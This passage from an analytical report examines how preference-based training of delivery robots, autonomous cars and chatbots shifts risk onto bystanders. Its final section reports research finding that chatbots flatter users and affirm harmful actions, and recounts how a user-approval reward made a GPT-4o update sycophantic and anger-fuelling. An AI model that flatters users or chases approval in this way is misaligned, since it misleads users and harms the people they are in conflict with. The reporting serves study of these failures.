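These labels don't determine how close the trained robot will pass. A robot must get near a person before hitting them, so the reward model may learn from the collision labels alone that being close is bad. The results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues tested robots trained with three learning algorithms in 500 simulated cases. With the first algorithm, robots trained on the formula collided in 4.6% of cases, against 17.4% for robots trained on human labels. With the second, the rates were 5.4% and 6.8%, a gap small enough to be chance. With the third, human labels did slightly better, at 7.0%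 against 7.4%, but the robot ran out of time in 31% of cases.

A formula can prevent simulated collisions about as well as human raters, and sometimes much better. It is less clear whether it gives pedestrians more room, because the researchers report collisions, time-outs and travel time for the trained robots but not time spent in danger zones. The simulated pedestrians follow a collision-avoidance algorithm and have no fear response. In a demonstration, a real robot avoided five pedestrians and reached its target.

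The formula has the advantage of being easy to criticise, since anyone can find the 0.1 and object to it. Raising it above about 0.26 would allow the worst exposure to outweigh extra progress. With human raters, a critic would first have to estimate how much the raters cared about pedestrians. On Coyne's extension model, the designers are responsible in either case, but with a formula they can hardly deny having chosen the number.

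### Watching from above

Researchers commonly evaluate these robots from a bird's-eye view, with people and robots shown as shapes moving across a floor plan. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this viewpoint affects how people judge a robot. They showed 24 people a robot passing a group of pedestrians in virtual reality. Each participant saw the same passes from above, from the nearest pedestrian's position (0.95 metres from the robot at the closest point) and from the farthest pedestrian's position (2.53 metres), then rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed on seven-point scales.

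Participants found the robot more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above, by just under half a standard deviation ($g = 0.45$, $p = 0.036$). The nearest position was also more disturbing than the farthest ($g = 0.48$), whereas ratings from above and from the farthest position were almost identical ($g = 0.03$). A rater watching from above therefore seems to judge the robot roughly as a distant pedestrian would, and to underestimate how disturbing it is for the person most at risk.

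The effect of viewpoint is modest. For one of the robot's paths, the average disturbance rating was 2.31 from above and 2.51 from nearby, both towards the calm end of the scale. Sociability ratings from the two viewpoints did not differ reliably ($g = 0.23$, $p = 0.21$). Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sociability scores from top-down simulations aren't valid for people on the ground, a stronger claim than their sociability data support.

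Their most useful finding may be that slowing down and dipping its head made the robot seem more sociable but no less disturbing. In some passes, the robot did this when it was about 2.5 metres away. From the nearest position, average sociability rose from 3.50 to 4.48. The disturbance rating also rose slightly, from 2.51 to 2.91, though that could easily be noise. A company that trained its robot on sociability ratings might end up with one that nods but passes just as close.

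Automatic measures agree poorly even with the judgements of people watching from above. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025), 70 people in Italy, Spain and France rated animations of 24 laboratory runs in which a real robot moved among real people. The researchers sorted the runs into two groups according to the ratings, and again according to 11 standard measures such as speed and distance from people. With all 11 measures, the agreement between the two groupings was −0.04, on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

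The best subset of measures reached a much higher agreement, 0.54, but some of that is probably luck, because the researchers picked the subset from 2,047 possible combinations using only 24 runs. The subset needs testing on new runs before anyone relies on it.

Closeness to people, speed and time to the goal were among the measures that best matched the ratings. SPLC's formula, by contrast, gives closeness the least influence. However, all the raters watched from above, so the study didn't compare viewpoints. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that an animation leaves out the psychological effect of sharing a space with the robot.

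### Asking people who met the robot

In an earlier study, *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) trained a system called FAPL on 1,500 comparisons of simulated runs. The comparisons came from ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics. Ten other people, with an average age of 22, then walked around an open space with the real robot and rated it for comfort and naturalness. Their ratings were used to evaluate the robot but not to train it.

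The researchers split participants by whether they had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot. The close group found FAPL clearly more comfortable than two alternatives. One person liked that it turned early to leave room, and another complained that a rival system kept stopping suddenly. The other group gave all the systems middling comfort scores, apparently because they had too little experience to judge. Averaging the two groups would have diluted the opinions of the people who had been close to the robot. With only ten participants, though, the size of the difference is uncertain.

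FAPL also provides some evidence that considerate raters can protect people they will never meet. In simulations with ten pedestrians, FAPL's robot spent 2.5% of the time within 0.3 metres of somebody, compared with 17.2% for the best system with a hand-written reward. The comparison slightly favours the raters, because the hand-written reward penalised closeness only below 0.2 metres, but they evidently cared about personal space.

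Wang and colleagues added a protection that doesn't depend on raters. They made the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, so that it couldn't learn to force its way through by making them yield.

A developer could go further and train on ratings from people who had come close to the robot. They would no longer be third parties in the strict sense, but they would know much more than an online rater about what a close pass is like. SACSoN, another navigation project, learns from how bystanders react, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire.

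Age and mobility matter regardless of who does the rating, because a robot's pass that a student finds mildly disturbing could knock an older person off balance. The average participant was 22 in the FAPL walking trial, 27 in the virtual-reality study and 31 in the survey of animations. Trudy Perez, who alleges that a delivery robot fractured her spine, was 73.

### Blocked pavements

On 31 August 2026 a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking the pavement. Their operator, Coco, said an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised for the inconvenience and said it cared about being a good neighbour in Chicago. The report mentions no injuries.

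Comparisons between clips of a single robot would miss this nuisance. Each robot may have moved acceptably, and the problem arose because there were so many in one place. Raters would have to see the whole pavement to catch it, or the operator would have to prevent it by limiting how many robots can use a stretch of pavement at once.

A cluster of robots that is an inconvenience for most people can cut off a wheelchair user's route entirely, because going around it can mean going down a kerb.

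The worst place for a robot to stop is probably a dropped kerb, the short ramp that lets wheels get from the road to the pavement. He and colleagues describe a failure that could easily happen there. When a pedestrian stays near FlowPilot at a crossing, the robot may stop and remain stuck until a human operator steps in. If it stopped on the ramp in front of a wheelchair user trying to leave the road, it could stay there because the person was nearby, while blocking the person's way out. The researchers don't report such an incident.

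Common safety metrics would give little warning, since a robot standing still on a ramp isn't colliding with anyone. Simulators can hide the problem too. In the FAPL simulations, pedestrians can move in any direction at any time, but a wheelchair user can't sidestep. Developers who want to protect wheelchair users should measure blocked access directly, for example by counting how often and for how long a robot stands on a dropped kerb.

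Pavement robots might also benefit disabled people. He and colleagues list powered wheelchairs among the possible uses of their navigation system, which would make some disabled people its users. WSOC TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring data-sharing and revenue schemes through which delivery robots could help improve access for pedestrians.

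If the money paid for smoother pavements and more ramps, wheelchair users might gain more from the robots than they lose. This depends on where a city spends it. A new ramp across town doesn't compensate somebody whose usual route is blocked, and until the money arrives the benefit is only a possibility. (Whether a city's permit also gives a company the right to impose these burdens is a question about consent.)

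### Injuries

Reports of injuries raise different problems from reports of blocked pavements. In October 2026, up to nine bus passengers were hurt when a bus and a delivery robot collided in Tallinn. The city's transport company and the robot's operator disagreed about what the robot did next. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reported that it left before the police arrived. According to Daily Baltic, the transport company said that leaving an accident without meeting the legal obligations of those involved may be an offence. One of the company's board members said that the police would have to establish what happened.

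According to The Machine Record, Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the robot waited and then left before the police came. Either way, passengers who have fallen on a bus need to know whom to contact, and a robot's training is unlikely to help with that. HALO's questions and SPLC's rules concern how a robot moves and don't specify what it should do after an accident. A remote operator could at least keep the robot at the scene.

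The collision also shows a gap in SPLC's top priority, which covers only collisions between the robot and a pedestrian. The Tallinn robot hit no pedestrian, and it made more progress by crossing on red than by waiting. If nobody was in its path, SPLC's formula would rate crossing above waiting by 0.7 to 0.3. Chen and colleagues designed the formula for simulated crowds without traffic, so the gap isn't a flaw in their experiment. A developer who reused the formula on a street would have to add rules for traffic lights and count harm to people the robot never touches.

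Other injury claims are still unproven. Besides the Perez lawsuit, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a man in New Jersey plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot struck him while he was riding a bicycle.

After the Tallinn collision, a Starship manager said that there were many lessons to learn but that exceptions happen, according to InternetUA's *Робот спричинив ДТП і втік* (2026). That may be fair, since any large fleet will have some accidents. But these reports don't give the number of deliveries or encounters per injury, so readers can't tell how exceptional the accidents are, or whether a human courier on a bicycle or in a van would have been safer. Operators know how far their robots travel and how often a person has to take over. If they published those figures alongside injuries and near misses, outsiders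 could calculate the risk to pedestrians and compare it with the risk from other delivery methods.

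## Autonomous cars and other road users

A car is much heavier and faster than a delivery robot, and the person it serves usually sits inside it. Passengers share some of the danger, but a collision with someone on foot is very one-sided. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate harm from the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes. For a car of mass $m_c$ that hits a stationary pedestrian of mass $m_p$ at speed $v$, their formula gives

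$$\Delta v_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{m_c}{m_c + m_p}\,v, \qquad \Delta v_{\text{car}} = \frac{m_p}{m_c + m_p}\,v.$$

If a 1,920 kg car hits an 80 kg person at 50 km/h, the person's speed changes by 48 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The people in the car are in much less danger, yet their preferences are more likely to influence how it drives.

### How preferences enter driving

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a driving model to imitate recorded driving. They then fine-tuned it on fewer than 500 scenes in which raters for Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had scored several possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10. The model earned more reward when its path was close to one the raters had scored highly. Cyclists in those scenes had no say in the scores and depended on the raters to consider their safety.

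Passengers' comfort also affects how a car drives. Engineers commonly measure it by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner penalises both. Both describe what someone inside the car feels. Driving straight past a cyclist at half a metre produces hardly any of either, while moving out to leave room produces a little of both. By rating rides for smoothness, passengers could therefore unintentionally teach a car to pass cyclists closely.

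### Driving styles chosen by the owner

Tesla lets owners choose how assertively their cars drive. Its Full Self-Driving system, or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates while a human driver supervises. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five speed profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
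| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

The car saves the driver's choice of profile for the next trip. It also takes account of speed limits, surrounding traffic and data from other Teslas. The manual tells drivers to watch for pedestrians and cyclists, but the profiles differ only in speed and lane choice.

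Before version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, owners had finer control and could set how far above the speed limit the car would go. A columnist for Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, wants that setting back, arguing that no one likes a car to stick to a limit of 50 when the surrounding traffic is doing 60. People beside the road might prefer the car to keep to the limit. In the collision above, raising the car's speed from 50 to 60 km/h raises the pedestrian's change in speed from 48 to nearly 58 km/h.

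Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated in August 2026 that the company had no plans to restore the setting that let drivers choose FSD's maximum speed, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the report, Tesla has shifted from reducing the number of times drivers take over to training FSD to suit the people in the car. Many owners say they take over because the speed is wrong for them. They want to set the speed themselves, while Tesla wants to learn their preferences, and neither side proposes asking pedestrians how fast the car should go.

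In October 2025 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode after social media posts described cars exceeding speed limits in that mode. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, quotes the agency's position that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. Tesla had reposted a description of the mode as one that weaves through traffic and suits people who are running late.

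Making the driver responsible protects other people only if the driver objects to what the car is doing, as with the remote operators of pavement robots. Someone who chose the Mad Max setting because they were late is unlikely to brake when the car speeds. Supervision works better against behaviour that nobody in the car wants, such as driving into oncoming traffic.

NHTSA's formal investigation, opened on 7 October 2025, concentrates on that second kind of behaviour. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that it covers 2.88 million cars. By 3 December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing order and 4 media reports that might be relevant, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). NHTSA asks in the letter about red lights, wrong-way driving, misuse of lanes and railway crossings.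 Its definition of the alleged defect does not include speeding, and it does not ask about the speed profiles.

NHTSA has acted against a selectable driving style before. From October 2020, some Teslas could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had enabled the feature in the profile settings and the car detected no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature on 53,822 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) acknowledges that the feature might increase the risk of collision, but the company knew of no crashes or injuries, so the recall protected people crossing the road before any known harm.

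The same reasoning could apply to speeding. In a 2023 recall of FSD, the agency wrote that software that lets a car exceed speed limits increases the risk of a crash, as Fortune (2023) reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a database of AI incidents, classified FSD's "Mad Max" mode as a hazard because it could plausibly cause injury, although no harm had been reported at that time (*Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving*, 2025).

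Tesla doesn't offer these five profiles in Europe, but drivers there can still choose an offset above the legal speed limit, according to GoAuto (2026). A spokesperson told GoAuto that Sweden would support EU approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, though the Swedish agency involved said it was still assessing its position. In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group reported that FSD had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that the system also tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. Removing the Mad Max profile therefore doesn't ensure that a car will keep to the limit or wait behind a bicycle.

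In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the operator is responsible for the speed, since no owner is driving.

Some failures, as in the Tallinn robot collision, probably have little to do with anyone's preferences. Another NHTSA investigation concerns FSD in poor visibility, and Electrek reports that one of the crashes under investigation killed a pedestrian.

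### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found a gap between moral judgement and personal choice. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in all. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for an autonomous car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

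The researchers then asked people to imagine riding in the car with a family member and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy it. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In a further survey, people were also less likely to buy a car if the government required such sacrifices, with a median of 21, compared with 59 without the rule.

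Participants were happy for other people to ride in cars that minimise deaths. If everyone then buys a car that protects its own passengers, more people die than under the arrangement most participants call moral. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this gives manufacturers an incentive to shift risk from passengers to weaker road users.

The result means that the wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of raters in preference training. The same person may favour one car when asked which is more moral and another when asked which they would ride in. A company that trains on purchases, ride ratings or selected profiles will mostly learn which car people would ride in.

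However, the surveys have people choose between their own death and someone else's, a choice most drivers will never face. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, points out that such dilemmas assume two options with certain outcomes, whereas a real driver can usually brake, swerve a little or slow down earlier.

In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans how an autonomous car should position itself in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. The study replaced certain death with small risks, so it isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that the dilemma may be milder in ordinary driving. Participants gave up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, though, and may be less generous when they are in a hurry.

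### Risk in ordinary driving

A car distributes risk whenever it sets its speed or its position in a lane. Goodall describes a patent in which an autonomous car driving between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody in the small cars agreed to this.

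Engineers can make such trade-offs explicit by multiplying the severity of each bad event by its probability. In a Google patent that Goodall also discusses, hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing useful information from a camera has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The numbers are only examples, but the method can put an injury to a stranger on the same scale as a worse view of a traffic light.

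Travel time can be measured on that scale too. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel. At those rates, a minute is worth about 22 cents, so a car should delay one passenger by a minute if that avoids a risk greater than about 1 in 42 million of killing a cyclist. A passenger choosing a speed profile is unlikely to make this calculation.

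### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that estimates risk for every road user it detects. It generates many possible paths, discards those that are too dangerous if a better one exists, and picks the remaining path with the best score. The car follows that path for one short time step and then plans again.

For each person and path, the planner calculates

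$$R = \max_t \; p_t H_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of a collision at time $t$ and $H_t$ is the estimated harm, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. A 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.5 is therefore a risk of 0.005. The researchers fitted the harm model to US crash records, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and sex.

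The planner then combines several principles. The first asks for the lowest total risk. With $n$ road users, its cost is the average

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i.$$

An average doesn't show how unequally risk is distributed, so the equality principle adds $J_E$, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. A path that gives everyone the same risk has $J_E = 0$.

Protection of the worst-off enters through

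$$J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1.$$

This cost depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because $H$ is at most 1, a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the cost, which partly makes up for leaving out probability. But if a crash with a cyclist would be equally severe on two paths and ten times as likely on one, $J_M$ is still the same for both.

The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk to someone who created the danger. The planner multiplies that person's risk by a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and subtracts the result from the cost. Breaking a traffic rule or following another vehicle too closely to avoid hitting it raises $r$. The mass and speed of motor vehicles bring more risk into traffic, so their drivers always have a small $r$, which favours pedestrians and cyclists.

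The discount also has dangers. A child who runs into the road breaks the same rule as a careless adult, and the planner has no information about age to tell them apart. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise a related problem with somebody who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. Their formula also divides the total risk, but not the discount, by $n$, so with two road users an $r$ above 0.5 would make the car favour paths that put the responsible person at greater risk. They intend the opposite, and dividing both terms by $n$ would fix this.

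Finally, the planner has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above that limit only when no path below it is available. In the researchers' example, a car behind some cyclists has to stay there if overtaking is too risky, however much time overtaking would save its passenger. The limit resembles the hard safety rules for robots, except that it applies to an estimated risk instead of a distance.

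Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in simulation on 2,000 scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

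Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave the car about the same risk as the selfish planner did. Risks to other people were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, though these groups still faced more risk than the car did. The comparison between planners suggests that selfish planning endangers other people for very little benefit to the passenger.

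The simulated crashes give weaker support. Other road users as a whole suffered less harm with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with both. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Their planner clearly reduced the risk it calculated for vulnerable people, but it is still uncertain whether it would reduce their injuries.

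### Three ways past a cyclist

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of path depends on the principle used. A car about to overtake a cyclist can take one of three paths. On path A, it stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it moves partly out of the lane, and on path C, it moves further towards oncoming traffic. The table gives each person's risk in chances per million.

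| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0 | 2.8 |

A car that considers only its passenger takes A. A car that minimises total risk takes B. A car that aims to spread risk equally takes C, as does one that protects whoever faces the greatest risk. This last principle is applied here to risk, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues apply it to harm alone.

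Path C is hard to justify by its effects on the two people alone, because compared with B it adds 0.8 to the passenger's risk and reduces the cyclist's by only 0.2. A planner that minimizes average risk plus $w$ times the difference between the two people's risks scores B at $2.5 + w$ and C at 2.8, so it switches to C once $w$ exceeds 0.3. It would therefore choose C if the two terms had equal weight. An engineer who sets $w$ is deciding how much extra risk fairness is worth, which is a philosophical question.

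Raters would also have to care a lot about the cyclist to choose C. If they count the cyclist's risk at $c$ times the passenger's, they prefer B to A when $c$ is above 0.5, and C to B only when $c$ is above 4. A reward learned from raters between these thresholds would lead the car to choose B, which minimises total risk in this case, while one learned from raters with $c$ below 0.5 would lead it to choose A, the close pass.

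A maximum acceptable risk of 5 for each person rules out A whatever the raters think. Taking responsibility into account can have the opposite effect. Suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and the planner discounts their risk by a fraction $r$. The weighted total risk is then $0.5 + 6(1-r)$ for A and $2 + 3(1-r)$ for B, so the car goes back to the close pass once $r$ exceeds 0.5. A cyclist riding at night without lights could lose most of the planner's protection when they need it.

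Geisslinger and colleagues don't fix the weights or the maximum. They want all road users to reach a social consensus on them, which would give cyclists a say. But they also call user choice an important requirement and propose studies of each user's preferred settings. If "user" means the car's owner, ethical settings could have the same problem as speed profiles, because owners could choose how much a cyclist's life counts just as they choose between Chill and Hurry.

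### Estimating risk from the other person's position

Two people can face different risks from the same manoeuvre because one of them knows less about what will happen. An autonomous car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly, while the driver has no idea that the car is about to cut in. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that estimates the other driver's point of view.

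Their planner predicts where other vehicles will go and how uncertain their drivers are about its own movements. It then balances risk against staying on its route at the desired speed. The egoistic version counts risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic version counts it from everyone else's, and the collective version takes the average of the two:

$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{egoistic}} + J_{\text{altruistic}}}{2}.$$

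A unit of risk counts the same whether the car or another road user bears it. If the figures in the cyclist example came from this planner, the collective version would choose B.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged and 65 from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two planners, to cover low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users.

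Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. If the car started with a risk of 2 per million and another driver with 3 per million, the car's risk would rise by at most 0.17 per million, while the other driver's would fall by 0.25 to 0.67 per million. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass.

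The altruistic planner put the car at much greater risk without consistently reducing other people's risk much further than the collective planner did. It had the highest combined risk of the three planners, which is a good reason to count the passenger's risk as well as everyone else's.

This consideration delayed the passenger very little. The average distance covered with the collective planner was at most about 1.2% less than with the egoistic one, and in some merging scenarios it was greater. The collective planner gave the car more freedom to take a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed it down to wait for a larger gap when they were uncertain.

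Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger's planner for treating risk as if it looked the same from every position. The criticism is fair about uncertainty, since the planner doesn't model what a driver can see in a blind spot, but less fair about severity. Geisslinger's harm formula gives a lighter road user a much larger change in speed in a collision, and it treats people outside vehicles separately.

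The collective-risk results also have limits. The other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react, and the researchers set the uncertainty about them by hand because models of it are still at an early stage. The researchers report no separate results for cyclists or pedestrians. No one asked the other drivers how safe they felt, so the planner protects them according to its own estimate of their position. That may be good enough for preventing collisions, which depend on physics, but less adequate for preventing fear.

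### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Crash data are more encouraging than the worry about selfish cars would suggest. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas, using data up to January 2025. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

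If these figures hold up, replacing a human driver with one of these taxis makes a cyclist much safer, even though the cyclist had no part in training it. But the result doesn't show that the remaining risk is fairly distributed. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 33 per million when a human driver passes. An 82% reduction lowers this to about 6 per million, the cyclist's risk on path A, but path B would halve the remaining risk.

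Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, although the crash reports come from a federal database. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the human benchmark depends partly on how researchers correct for this. Nearly 57 million miles is too few to compare deaths, because American traffic overall has only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven much further since then, but any results apply only to the cities and roads where the company operates. Injury counts also leave out people who were frightened but unhurt, such as a cyclist who had to brake hard.

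We can infer little from Waymo's record about a Tesla in Mad Max mode, because the Tesla has different software, a human supervisor and an owner who chose to go faster. Tesla has promoted FSD as far safer than human driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claims weak and misleading.

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data an outsider would need to calculate a better rate, including monthly mileage with FSD engaged. Tesla must also state the number of alleged injuries and deaths in each incident. The required spreadsheet has no column for whether the injured person was inside the car, on a bicycle or on foot, so investigators would have to work that out from the accompanying crash summaries and police reports.

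## Chatbots and software agents that affect people other than the user

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, the sister usually doesn't know that the conversation took place. The chatbot gets only the user's side of the story, and only the user can rate its reply. That reply may lead the user to send the sister an angry message or withhold an apology she is waiting for.

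A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with their sister is an especially poor source of information about the sister's interests. The user has a stake in winning the quarrel and rates the reply before it has had any effect on her, whereas a rater watching a delivery robot sees at least part of what happens to a pedestrian. Even a user who loves their sister may give a high rating to advice that ends up hurting her.

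### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it is in personal advice and how it affects the people who receive it. They tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had found all of these posters at fault, but the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

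The models did not side with every user, but they missed about half of the cases in which other people thought the user had treated someone badly, about as many as a coin toss would have missed. The 51% covers only posts deliberately chosen because their writers had lost the vote. It does not measure the rate of bad advice in everyday use, where users are sometimes in the right and affirming them is good advice.

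The other two tests were broader. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 47% higher. (The gap appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%.) On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time. That figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave a clear verdict on just 1,432 of the statements, so clear approval came to roughly a tenth of the whole set.

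Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such replies affect users. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. Participants in both experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

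Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and added a third experiment. This experiment repeated the imagined disputes with 801 people and told some of them that the reply came from a human. The table gives the difference between the flattering and the critical reply, in points on the seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
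|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| The participant's own dispute | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own lives. Willingness to repair fell by about 10%, compared with 28% in the first experiment. A 10% drop is still large for one short conversation, and some users have such conversations often.

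Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. A company that trained on those ratings would teach its model to give replies that make apologies less likely. A label warning that an AI wrote the reply would not help the person on the other side of the quarrel, because participants who believed this trusted the reply less but were influenced by it just as much.

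The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Because this analysis was exploratory, it suggests an explanation but does not establish one. Participants wrote a letter to the other person, which was the closest the researchers came to studying that person. After critical replies, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

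The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much flattery made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them more conciliatory. If the difference came mostly from criticism, a flattered user may treat the other person no worse than someone who never consulted a chatbot. The participants were all in the United States and reported their intentions, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

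Sometimes a user shouldn't apologize. Someone who has just left a violent partner may need to hear that leaving was right, and a chatbot that pressed for reconciliation could put them in danger. A user's lower willingness to make amends harms the other person only if the user has something to make amends for.

### How user ratings entered ChatGPT's training

The experiments show why training on approval could harm third parties. OpenAI used approval data to train an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the widely used ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The last two behaviours can affect whoever the user is angry with.

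OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple version of the arithmetic shows how a new signal can do that. Let the total reward be

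$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on user ratings. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering reply 2 points above the balanced one. The flattering reply's lead is then $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$, so it wins once $w$ exceeds one third. Nobody has to decide that flattery is good. The engineers only have to raise $w$ a little too far. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

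The company's pre-release checks relied heavily on the same kind of evidence. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, which was predictable because the model flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. Its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, which does not include harm from ordinary users acting on bad advice.

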